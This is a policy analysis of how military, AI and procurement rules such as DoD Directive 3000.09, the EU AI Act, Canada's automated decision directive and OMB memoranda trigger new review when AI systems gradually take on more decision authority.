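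The first approval, required before formal development, is easier to miss when a weapon changes gradually. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review in others. An update to software already in service may never go through such a review. The second approval, required before fielding, is harder to avoid because fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype.

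The exemptions from senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised defences for staffed bases and crewed platforms, similar defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

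The department's acquisition guidance must require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A working group from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing and AI offices can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if a military service or agency asks. As with medical devices, the organisation that wants the change usually makes the first judgment about whether it needs a review.

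The directive is stricter about changes in use than the FDA's rules, which did not require the hospital to get approval before reordering its radiologists' reading list. Combatant commanders, who direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption unless that change has been specifically approved. For example, a base might have guns that shoot down incoming drones under an operator's supervision. If a commander took the same guns on an attack and let them select enemy vehicles as targets, the exemption would no longer apply, even if the guns themselves were unchanged.

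### Five differences that can void an approval

A substantial difference in any of five respects can require a modified weapon to go through both approvals again. The examples below use a hypothetical drone that officials approved to find and attack air-defence radars in a desert.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| System algorithms | A new model recognises radars by their shape as well as their signals |
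| Intended missions | The drone escorts aircraft instead of clearing a route before they arrive |
| Intended environments | The drone flies over towns |
| Intended targets | The drone also attacks trucks that carry missiles |
| Expected countermeasures | The enemy is likely to use decoys that imitate radars |

The last difference depends on the enemy rather than the engineers. But the rule applies to modified versions of a weapon, so new enemy decoys would not clearly trigger a senior review if the drone stayed the same. The monitoring regime might still prompt more tests.

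Under the directive, as under the FDA's rule, changes are measured against the version that officials approved. This offers some protection against small changes adding up in weapons that have already had a senior review.

The amount of protection depends on how "substantially" is interpreted, which the directive leaves to judgment, much as the FDA does with "significantly". The wording of the original approval matters too, since changes are less likely to fall outside a broad approval.

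The list also omits the human role. Suppose one person supervises each drone at first, and two years later one person supervises 20. The algorithms, missions, environments, targets and countermeasures could all be unchanged. Good monitoring would detect the change in use, but the directive does not make a staffing cut a reason for new senior review. Under Fairfax's reading of the US plant rule, a similar cut at a chemical plant could require a review.

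### When a software change requires new tests

A separate testing rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon's initial operational tests, further changes must be verified and tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. The software tests must also identify any new operating states.

An operating state describes the system's status. A hypothetical attack drone might have five: searching, tracking, waiting for an operator, attacking and returning. A state transition matrix records which state can follow which. Five states give 5 × 4 = 20 possible moves between them, and the designers would allow only some. A semi-autonomous drone, for instance, should not be able to go from tracking to attacking without first waiting for an operator.

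Each new or revised state gets additional tests, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Suppose engineers add a sixth state, "lost contact", for times when jamming cuts the radio link. This makes 6 × 5 = 30 possible moves, ten more than before. Tests of the new state alone would show how the drone behaves while it is out of contact, but they might not reveal that it can go from waiting to lost contact and then to attacking without an operator's decision. An engineer might have allowed the move from lost contact to attacking so that a drone could finish an attack that an operator had already approved.

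Neither the plant rule nor the FDA's flowchart is this specific about when a software change calls for testing the whole system. However, the directive doesn't make whole-system tests automatic, and they depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic testing. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

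The matrix also describes only the machine. If an operator used to study each target for several minutes and now approves each one in seconds, the drone still passes through the waiting state every time. A retrained model that finds different targets may not add a state either, although its accuracy would need testing as a software change.

### How much can software do in a semi-autonomous weapon?

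The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves the main gap for creeping automation. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize them, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. The weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator retains control over the decision to select targets. A military service could add these functions one at a time over several years.

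In the following invented example, a unit with attack drones adds autonomy in four stages. The last column shows the operators' total working time divided by the number of possible targets.

| Stage | Change | Operators | Possible targets per hour | Operator time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operators search the video themselves | 3 | 12 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | Software finds and tracks vehicles | 3 | 20 | 9 minutes |
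| 2 | Software identifies the vehicles and alerts an operator | 3 | 30 | 6 minutes |
| 3 | Software ranks the targets, and one operator leaves | 2 | 40 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | Software times the shot, and another operator leaves | 1 | 60 | 1 minute |

An operator selects every target at every stage, which is the one decision the directive reserves for a person, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous. But the software gains a great deal of decision authority. It finds, labels and ranks the targets, and the remaining operator works through the resulting list with one-fifteenth of the original time for each decision.

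These changes could still be an improvement, since software might identify vehicles better than tired people do, and a minute might be enough to check a clear picture. If they are not, a lawyer could argue under the directive that someone with a minute per target no longer controls the selection, or that the weapon no longer allows "appropriate levels of human judgment." But the Arms Control Association points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined. The directive sets no minimum time or crew, and officials must record the reason for an exemption only until the system is fielded. If the changes come later, it is not obvious who would reopen the question.

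The Nunn-McCurdy rules require the Pentagon to review a major weapons programme when its accumulated cost growth passes a set threshold, but the directive has no equivalent trigger for accumulated delegation to machines.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything else that is not a weapon system. For example, a program might recommend targets to a headquarters, whose staff then order an attack with ordinary artillery. If the department considers the program a planning tool, none of the directive's rules about states, operators or approvals apply to it.

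### Maven's growth from image analysis to targeting

Maven is the best-known US example of a military AI system whose role has grown. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could pick out objects in drone footage that analysts had too little time to watch. The Maven Smart System now supports intelligence work and targeting. CSIS reports that in March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg designated it a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the department's acquisition system. The decision also made it, in effect, central to the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The Marine Corps has a service-wide licence, and the Army has its own contract.

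A military system can take on a much larger role in targeting without triggering senior review. Software that outlines trucks in a video is plainly not a weapon. Software that helps people choose which trucks to attack is closer to one, but a person still selects the target and a separate weapon hits it. The department could classify such software as a non-weapon or as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and neither would require senior review.

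The designation, some contracts and Maven's general purpose are public, but CSIS does not report whether Maven has been through senior review or whether anyone reassessed the whole system as its role expanded. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Testing and legal reviews may have covered Maven thoroughly without public announcement. The case is therefore good evidence that a military system can move from analysis to targeting within a decade, but not that Maven did so without scrutiny.

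Maven's designers built it to show commanders what is happening, and CSIS doubts that it can easily become a system for planning missions, keeping aircraft apart and directing thousands of drones in real time. A new assessment would have to consider whether it can do this work, because good performance in the old job is weak evidence of how it would perform in the new one.

Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, grew in a similar way under much greater pressure. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. Developers later added drone coordination, identification of friend and foe, secure messaging and live video with AI analysis, as troops needed them. CSIS considers this bottom-up growth a major reason for Delta's success and contrasts it with grand American plans that take years to reach users. If CSIS is right, a review trigger that halted every addition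 would lose much of what makes such software useful. A trigger based on accumulated additions would interrupt the developers less often.

### Urgent waivers and the missing count

In a case of urgent military need, the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not limit how long a waiver can last or set a deadline for the weapon to go through the full process afterwards. A chemical plant that followed the Joint Research Centre's criteria could not leave a temporary change open-ended.

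Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

This makes it harder for the department to forget a waiver or keep it quiet, but Congress learns of the waiver afterwards, and the law does not limit how long a waiver can last. The duty also covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot end the duty by issuing a new version. But if a new version required senior review for fewer weapons, there would be fewer requirements to waive.

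There appears to be no public count of senior reviews, refusals or waivers. Congress may know more, because its 2025 defence act requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act adds legal reviews to those reports. Even if a count were published, a low number could mean either that the armed forces field few autonomous weapons or that they design and label weapons to stay within the exemptions.

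### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review the directive every year to keep up with AI's capabilities.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of 2 December 2026, there was no sign of a published revision. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it, so the 2023 text, the latest public version, may no longer be in force.

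NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves. This rule is an event trigger for suppliers' updates. It covers AI systems in general, not only weapons, so it could affect systems outside the directive. Its stated purpose is to protect American forces from losing control of their tools to vendors or adversaries. However, an official could satisfy the rule by approving each update without considering the updates' combined effect, and the rule doesn't cover changes that the military makes itself.

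The memorandum gave officials 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI systems and for sustaining high-security systems. If those methods include retesting after many small changes, they could cover software such as Maven more directly than the directive does. According to LawAI, the 2026 defence act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses.

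### The case for faster fielding

The White House argues in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with unnecessary bureaucracy while competitors kept deploying the technology. CSIS makes a more detailed military argument. Most drones need a continuous link to an operator, which electronic warfare, terrain or distance can cut, and a strike by one small drone may need three to six people. Greater autonomy would help with both problems and let soldiers work further from the fighting. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so even modest improvements could matter a great deal.

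Delay also has drawbacks that a review board may not see. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each engagement while the United States deliberates. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests, since the CSIS paper describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems but elsewhere concludes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has only come closest.

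In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticises the "lagging pace" at which the military acquires innovative technologies. The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations.

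New Pentagon guidance may increase the number of software changes that the military services have to assess. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance, called "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September 2026. If AI helps developers produce updates faster, a service will more often have to decide whether a weapon still resembles the one that officials approved.

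The argument for speed seems strongest for defence against drones, since a slow approval can leave troops exposed to an attack already under way. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". But many counter-drone weapons may already be exempt from senior review, because they defend bases and vehicles under an operator's supervision. Their delays may come from ordinary purchasing and approval procedures, which the Pentagon can shorten without weakening Directive 3000.09.

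### Objections to a rapid rewrite

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He questioned whether anyone had properly analysed how changes to the directive might increase risks to American forces (Gallego, 2026). The main concern is that less testing or weaker review could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians.

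Gallego also suggests that an adversary could cause such an accident on purpose. It might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians in a country that hosts American forces, hoping the country would then close its bases or airspace to them. This is a reason to take the fifth difference in the directive seriously, since a weapon that is safe against known tricks may fail against new ones. The letter gives no example of such an attack succeeding, so this is a risk to test for rather than an established pattern.

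Two of Gallego's questions mention AI-enabled decision support systems, including their targeting recommendations. The senator therefore treats software that advises people as part of the same problem, even though the directive may not apply to it.

Human Rights Watch has a more basic disagreement with supporters of the directive, about which decisions a military may delegate at all. It campaigns for a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibit weapons without it. Better review triggers would not satisfy that demand, because senior officials could still approve an autonomous weapon after a thorough review. But the treaty would also need a way to detect a gradual loss of control, because a weapon that complied when new could stop complying after several updates.

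### What the 2027 defence bill would change

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law, in the version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act that it finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that the text would also require:

- supervision by human operators and a way to intervene or stop the system
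- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The repository is the most useful addition for detecting accumulated change. A commander who sees one odd recommendation may dismiss it, as Nimrod crews dismissed individual fuel leaks, but an analyst with records from many units could find a trend. The repository would only supply the data for an outcome trigger, however, and someone would still have to decide how many near misses require a review of the whole system.

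The committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). The bill would have the department classify autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by the human judgment they need to limit risks to life and safety. Level 1 is for those that would pose little or no risk if they failed, and Level 2 is for those that would pose moderate to high risk. Because the bill includes AI capabilities, it could cover targeting software that is not legally a weapon. It could also create a new review trigger if the department had to reclassify a system whose role had become more dangerous. But a system that started at Level 2 could gain far more authority without changing level.

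The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI while keeping humans ultimately responsible for the use of force. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, with the bill's provision that writes the 2023 policy into law.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Senate committee's provisions are therefore a proposal, and the final act may omit or weaken them.

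### Treating targeting software as a weapon

CSIS proposes to change the definition of "autonomous weapon system," on which the whole directive depends. The term would cover any agent, in a munition or in software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. In CSIS's view, the important decisions increasingly happen in the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once, while people tend to apply the term to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive.

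Under the current directive, an army could connect a target-selecting program to a fleet of simple drones and try to avoid review by arguing that neither is an autonomous weapon, because the program carries no explosive and the drones only follow commands. An official could reasonably reply that the program and drones together already are one. The CSIS definition would settle the dispute by making the program itself subject to review.

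This definition would do less about gradual delegation. Maven would not become an autonomous weapon under it as long as people select the targets, and neither would the invented drone unit's software, even at stage 4. CSIS also suggests, more broadly, that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would bring targeting software under the rules for semi-autonomous weapons, including rules on legal review, testing and operator training. Senior review would still start only when the software began to select and engage targets without an operator.

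The broader wording would also cover weather forecasts, supply software, translation tools and many other systems that can contribute to a strike. Reviewing them all would overwhelm reviewers, so the department would have to limit review to software that finds, ranks or assigns targets, or to a similar set of functions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing definitions, arguing that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

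CSIS wants the new definition together with faster experimentation and fielding, so its proposal is not mainly meant to slow deployment. The two aims are compatible if the department can recognise most updates as minor and reserve senior review for those that transfer significant authority. To do that for the drone unit, the department would have to record how many targets the software proposes, how long an operator considers each one and how often the operator rejects one, as well as whether an operator selects the target.

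## What do AI laws and purchasing rules require when a system changes?

A welfare agency or public hospital has no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, but more general rules can interrupt its adoption of AI. If the changes are large enough, AI laws require a new assessment of the changed system, and purchasing laws require suppliers to compete again for the changed contract.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

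The EU AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, including those that sort emergency patients or help decide who receives public benefits. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

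Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the current user keeps using the system. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system's release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128, which explains the rule but is not binding, is slightly stricter because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

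Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, much as an American manufacturer does in a predetermined change control plan. This could help with changes that accumulate, because a provider that planned from the start to let a triage score sort the queue, hide alerts and reroute patients would have to assess all three functions together. A provider that added them later without having planned them would judge each one separately as it was added.

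The definition refers to "a change" and does not tell providers to add successive changes together. Their combined effect may still matter when a requirement includes a number. For example, a provider might declare that its system catches 95% of urgent cases, then release ten updates that each lower the figure slightly. The update that takes it below 95% affects compliance, even if that update is small. The Act's human oversight requirement has no such number. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and a series of updates could make oversight harder without any one of them clearly breaking the rule.

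Assessment mainly covers the product, although Article 25 extends the rule to the organisations that use it. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. So does a hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. This is a useful trigger for function creep, but it is less useful when software takes over more of a task whose purpose stays the same.

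Much then depends on how the provider described the system's use. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the instructions for a triage tool say that a nurse assesses every patient, a hospital that cuts its night staff may be breaking its duty to follow them. But the cut may not count as modifying the system, so it would not necessarily require a new conformity assessment.

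Article 27 comes closer to covering the institution. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess how most stand-alone high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment describes the body's procedures and arrangements for human oversight, and the body must update it if it considers that any of this has changed. The loss of the night nurse would be a good reason to update it. But the hospital decides whether anything has changed, and it assesses one system at a time.

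The high-risk duties do not apply yet because Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The deadline for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

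Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a later fixed deadline. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early and describe each update as minor.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal rules start from the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists or replaces officials' judgment in decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places it at one of four levels. The government has amended the directive since 2023, but the version from that year shows how the levels work:

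| Level | Likely effects | Expert review | Approval | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | None | None | May be automatic |
| II | Moderate, short-term | At least one expert | None | May be automatic |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department | A person |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | Treasury Board | A person |

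From level II upwards, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

The department must review and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department has to reassess a system if it upgrades the system's analytical abilities, applies it to a different group of people or uses it for another service. It does not have to reassess the system for routine maintenance, security patches, a move to cloud hosting, or retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works.

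The guide defines automation broadly. The directive covers a benefits office that buys a tool to summarise claimants' files for officers deciding eligibility, even though an officer still decides every claim. It also covers an office that tries the tool in a small pilot, if the results contribute to decisions about real people. It does not cover a program that only checks whether a claimant has filled in every box. The directive can therefore apply at the first step of creeping automation, when software begins to determine what an official reads.

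Neither document directs departments to add up successive changes. But an updated assessment covers the whole current system, so a system that has become more consequential should score higher. If it moves from level II to level III, the deputy head must approve it and a person must make the final decision. The levels therefore work as a rough trigger for reviewing accumulated changes, though a system can gain considerable authority while staying at the same level. At level III, an official who accepts every recommendation still meets the requirement that a person make the final decision.

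The directive applies to a system within a decision process, which is broader than a product but narrower than an institution. The guide's examples do not include staffing cuts, although the list is open-ended. The directive also does not cover some powerful institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, sets the rules for civilian federal agencies in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for patient diagnosis or risk assessment. A system is not exempt because a person checks its output.

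Before an agency uses a high-impact AI system, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The assessment must include a schedule for repeating it and a procedure for reassessment after a significant modification. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for changes in the software, the data and the context of use.

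The definition of a significant modification fits creeping automation unusually well. It covers an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which people use it, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. If the invented emergency department were in a federal veterans' hospital, losing the second night nurse could qualify. The hospital assessed the triage score as a suggestion that a nurse would check, and that description would now be misleading.

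Like the EU definition, this one does not expressly require agencies to add up their changes. But its test is whether the old evaluation still describes the system, which means comparing the system with a fixed baseline. A reviewer applying that test at month 24 would have trouble concluding that the evaluation still describes the system, even though someone who checked only the latest update each time might have found that none of the eight made it misleading.

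However, these rules can miss a system that becomes high-impact gradually. OMB notes that AI can contribute to a decision in a high-impact field without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. A fraud score might start as one of six things a caseworker considers, and two years later busy caseworkers may look at little else. The score would then be high-impact, but the agency had no duty under these rules to monitor how people used it in the meantime. An agency's chief AI officer may revisit a classification at any time, but the definition sets no date for doing so.

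Automation can also enter an agency through pilots. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency lets people choose whether to take part and follows the practices where it can. The memorandum sets no maximum length, so a pilot could outlast its purpose, as temporary changes do in chemical plants.

| Rule | Unit | Point of comparison | Does it expressly add changes together? |
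|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly the product | The initial conformity assessment and the Act's requirements | No |
| Canadian directive | A system within a decision process | The previous impact assessment | No, but a higher score can raise the level |
| M-25-21 | A use of AI, including its context | Earlier evaluations, training and documentation | No |

None of these three rules includes an instruction like the FDA's to assess changes both separately and together, and none requires an assessment of the institution as a whole. M-25-21 comes closest, because it requires most agencies to compile an inventory of their AI uses every year. A reader of one benefits office's inventory might notice that separate tools now summarise, score and rank the same claims, but the memorandum includes no instruction to look for this.

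### When a supplier adds AI to something already bought

An institution can acquire AI without a new purchase when a supplier updates software it already uses, for example by adding recommended decisions to a case-management system. The companion memorandum on purchasing, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, addresses this only weakly. It says agencies "should consider, where relevant" requiring suppliers to notify them before adding AI features to a service under contract. By contrast, NSPM-11 requires government approval before a company materially modifies AI that national security staff depend on.

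M-25-22 has firmer requirements for testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. When the agency runs its own tests, it must use data that it has defined and that the supplier should not be able to see. The agency therefore has a better chance of measuring what an update did than of hearing about it in advance.

Both memoranda exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Under M-25-22, agencies check whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial functions besides AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text is exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI probably is not.

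A product can therefore lose its exemption without anyone noticing. Suppose caseworkers use an exempt word processor to write letters refusing benefits, and an update adds a feature that drafts the reasons. A few people try it at first, but a year later most letters start as the software's draft. The product may no longer be exempt, but there has been no purchase to make a contracting officer check.

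Older contracts come up for review when an agency wants to extend them. M-25-22, issued in April 2025, applies to any option to extend a contract that an agency exercises more than 180 days after the memorandum's issuance. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), makes the exercise of an option the latest point at which agencies should modify existing contracts. An agency could use the option date as a calendar trigger to ask how much the service has changed since it signed the contract. It has some bargaining power then because the supplier wants the extension.

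### One contract under Article 72

Public buyers in the EU must normally hold a competition for contracts above certain values. Article 72 of Directive 2014/24 specifies when a buyer can change a contract without a new competition. Without these limits, a buyer could hold a competition for a small contract and then enlarge the contract for the same supplier.

Its low-value exemption covers changes worth less than 10% of the initial contract value for goods and services, or 15% for construction. The value must also be below the EU threshold for that type of contract, and the change must not alter the contract's overall nature. If there are several changes, the buyer adds up their net value, so small changes can together exceed the limits and lose the exemption.

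Article 72 also allows larger changes in two situations. In the first, the buyer needs additional goods or services, and changing supplier would be both impractical for technical or economic reasons and very inconvenient or costly. In the second, the buyer could not have foreseen the need for the change, and the contract keeps its overall nature. In both situations, the price increase must not exceed 50% of the original contract's value. This limit applies to each change separately, as long as the buyer is not splitting up changes to evade the directive.

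Suppose a public hospital buys triage software for €1 million and later makes six changes. The low-value limit is €100,000 in total, which is below the EU threshold for such services. The 50% limit is €500,000 per change.

| Change | Price | Running total | Low-value limit | 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The score sorts the queue | €40,000 | €40,000 | Within | Within |
| 2. The software pre-fills orders | €45,000 | €85,000 | Within | Within |
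| 3. A free update reroutes patients unless a nurse objects | €0 | €85,000 | Within | Within |
| 4. More screens in the waiting room | €30,000 | €115,000 | Over | Within |
| 5. Extension to a second hospital | €450,000 | €565,000 | Over | Within |
| 6. Extension to a third hospital | €450,000 | €1,015,000 | Over | Within |

The fourth change takes the total over €100,000, so the hospital can no longer rely on the low-value exemption. It would need other grounds in Article 72 or a new competition. The last column shows only that no change breaks the price limit, and the hospital would still have to meet the other conditions. If it could, the six changes would more than double the value of the contract, because the 50% limit applies to each change separately.

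Money-based tests miss the third change because it adds nothing to the total, even though it lets software choose where a patient goes and gives a nurse only five minutes to object. The screens use up the exemption, although they delegate nothing. Procurement law mainly protects competition, and price is a reasonable measure of how much business a supplier has gained without competing for it. Price is a poor measure of delegation because a supplier can switch on a feature for every customer at almost no cost.

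Article 72 also has a test that does not depend on price. A change is substantial, and generally requires a new competition, if it makes the contract materially different in character, for example by considerably extending its scope or adding conditions that would have attracted other bidders. Even a free update could be substantial under this test. But a buyer who uses the low-value exemption only has to check whether the contract's overall nature has changed, so the cheapest changes get the least scrutiny.

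A buyer can also include a clause in the original contract that allows later changes, whatever they cost. The clause must be clear, precise and unequivocal, and it must not allow changes to the contract's overall nature. A clause that lists a queue-sorting module and a date for it might qualify, but one that lets the supplier "improve the service from time to time" probably would not.

The European Commission's 2026 work programme includes a revision of the procurement directives, but Article 72 still applies until a replacement takes effect. Legislators could make it more useful for reviewing creeping automation by applying the 50% limit to the total of all changes, as they already do with the 10% limit. They could also treat the transfer of a decision from staff to software as a sign of substantial change, regardless of price.

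### Changes beyond the original scope in US law

US law relies less on percentages. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires federal agencies to award contracts through open competition. An agency can modify a contract within its original scope, but work beyond that scope is in effect a new purchase and needs its own competition or a legal justification for avoiding one. The courts and the Government Accountability Office, which hears suppliers' protests, compare the modified contract with the one suppliers originally competed for. They consider the type of work, the cost, the length of the contract, and whether bidders could reasonably have expected the change.

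Because this baseline is fixed, a long series of modifications could in principle add up to a different contract. In practice, the result depends on how broadly the agency wrote the original contract. In *AT&T Communications v. Wiltel* (1993), a federal appeals court considered a telecommunications contract that the government had modified to add T3 circuits, each with about 28 times the capacity of the T1 lines already in the contract. Wiltel, a competitor, argued that the government should have invited new bids. The court disagreed because the original competition had been for a comprehensive range of services and the contract had anticipated technical improvements.

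An agency that bought "decision support, including future enhancements" could make a similar argument about AI. A contract for a tool that only summarises files would leave less room for that argument, so the doctrine has more force when the contract narrowly describes what the software may do.

The doctrine also takes effect only when someone invokes it, normally a company that wanted the work. A free update may not require a contract modification, in which case competitors have little to notice or challenge. Patients and benefit claimants, who have the most to lose when work is delegated to a system without assessment, generally have no right to bring such a protest.

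Even a successful protest leads to a new competition, not a safety review. The new competition could still help, because the agency would have to write down what it now wants the system to do. For example, an agency that invited bids for software to "reroute patients unless a nurse objects within five minutes" would have to show that requirement to its lawyers and clinicians.

### Contract terms that would help

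Buyers can put review triggers in their contracts without waiting for the law. The most developed public example is a new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause before formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters because suppliers often reserve the right to change their products. The clause would not cover a triage score from a conventional statistical model.

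M-25-22 suggests a contract term on advance notice but does not require one. The GSA clause makes some notice compulsory, but for a different purpose. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that a supplier must report a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it. The notice may therefore arrive after the change has taken effect. A feature that works well and takes over part of a decision would not require this notice. For creeping automation, a better term would require notice before any update that adds a recommendation, alters a default or shortens the time to object.

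Notice is more useful if the buyer can test the update. Under the GSA clause, a supplier that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side. This period is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Zava points out that a buyer without a set of test cases gains little from this period. Suppose an emergency department sees 3,000 patients in 30 days and one in 1,000 has a heart attack with unusual symptoms. The department can expect three such patients, too few to compare two versions, so it needs a store of past cases.

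**Keeping new features off by default** would prevent a supplier from introducing AI functions without the buyer's approval. M-25-22 does not require this, although it directs agencies to ensure before a feature's release that it will comply with M-25-21. A hospital's contract could require the supplier to deliver every new AI function switched off, and let only a named official switch it on after signing and dating a record of what the function will do and what staff will stop doing. This works best for separate functions. A retrained model that only gives different scores can't be switched off separately, so the buyer would have to control the release of the whole version.

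**Access to logs** lets the buyer check afterwards what the system did. For AI agents, the GSA clause requires a summary of recorded intermediate steps, the sources the system retrieved, its choice of models and access by human reviewers. The supplier must provide only what the system performs and records, and can use an interim method if a required capability does not yet exist. The summary would help an investigator reconstruct a single discharge. To follow delegation over time, a hospital would also want to know how often staff changed the output and how long they had it on screen.

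**A right to return to the earlier version** gives the buyer a remedy if tests or logs reveal a problem. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require this right when a new version fails to meet performance standards. Canada's directive also supports returning to an earlier version, because suppliers of proprietary software must deliver every released version to the department, which must keep them safe. The government retains the right to test these versions for an audit or investigation. A department that has kept the first version could run it and the current one on the same cases to measure the total difference, including changes that looked trivial one at a time.

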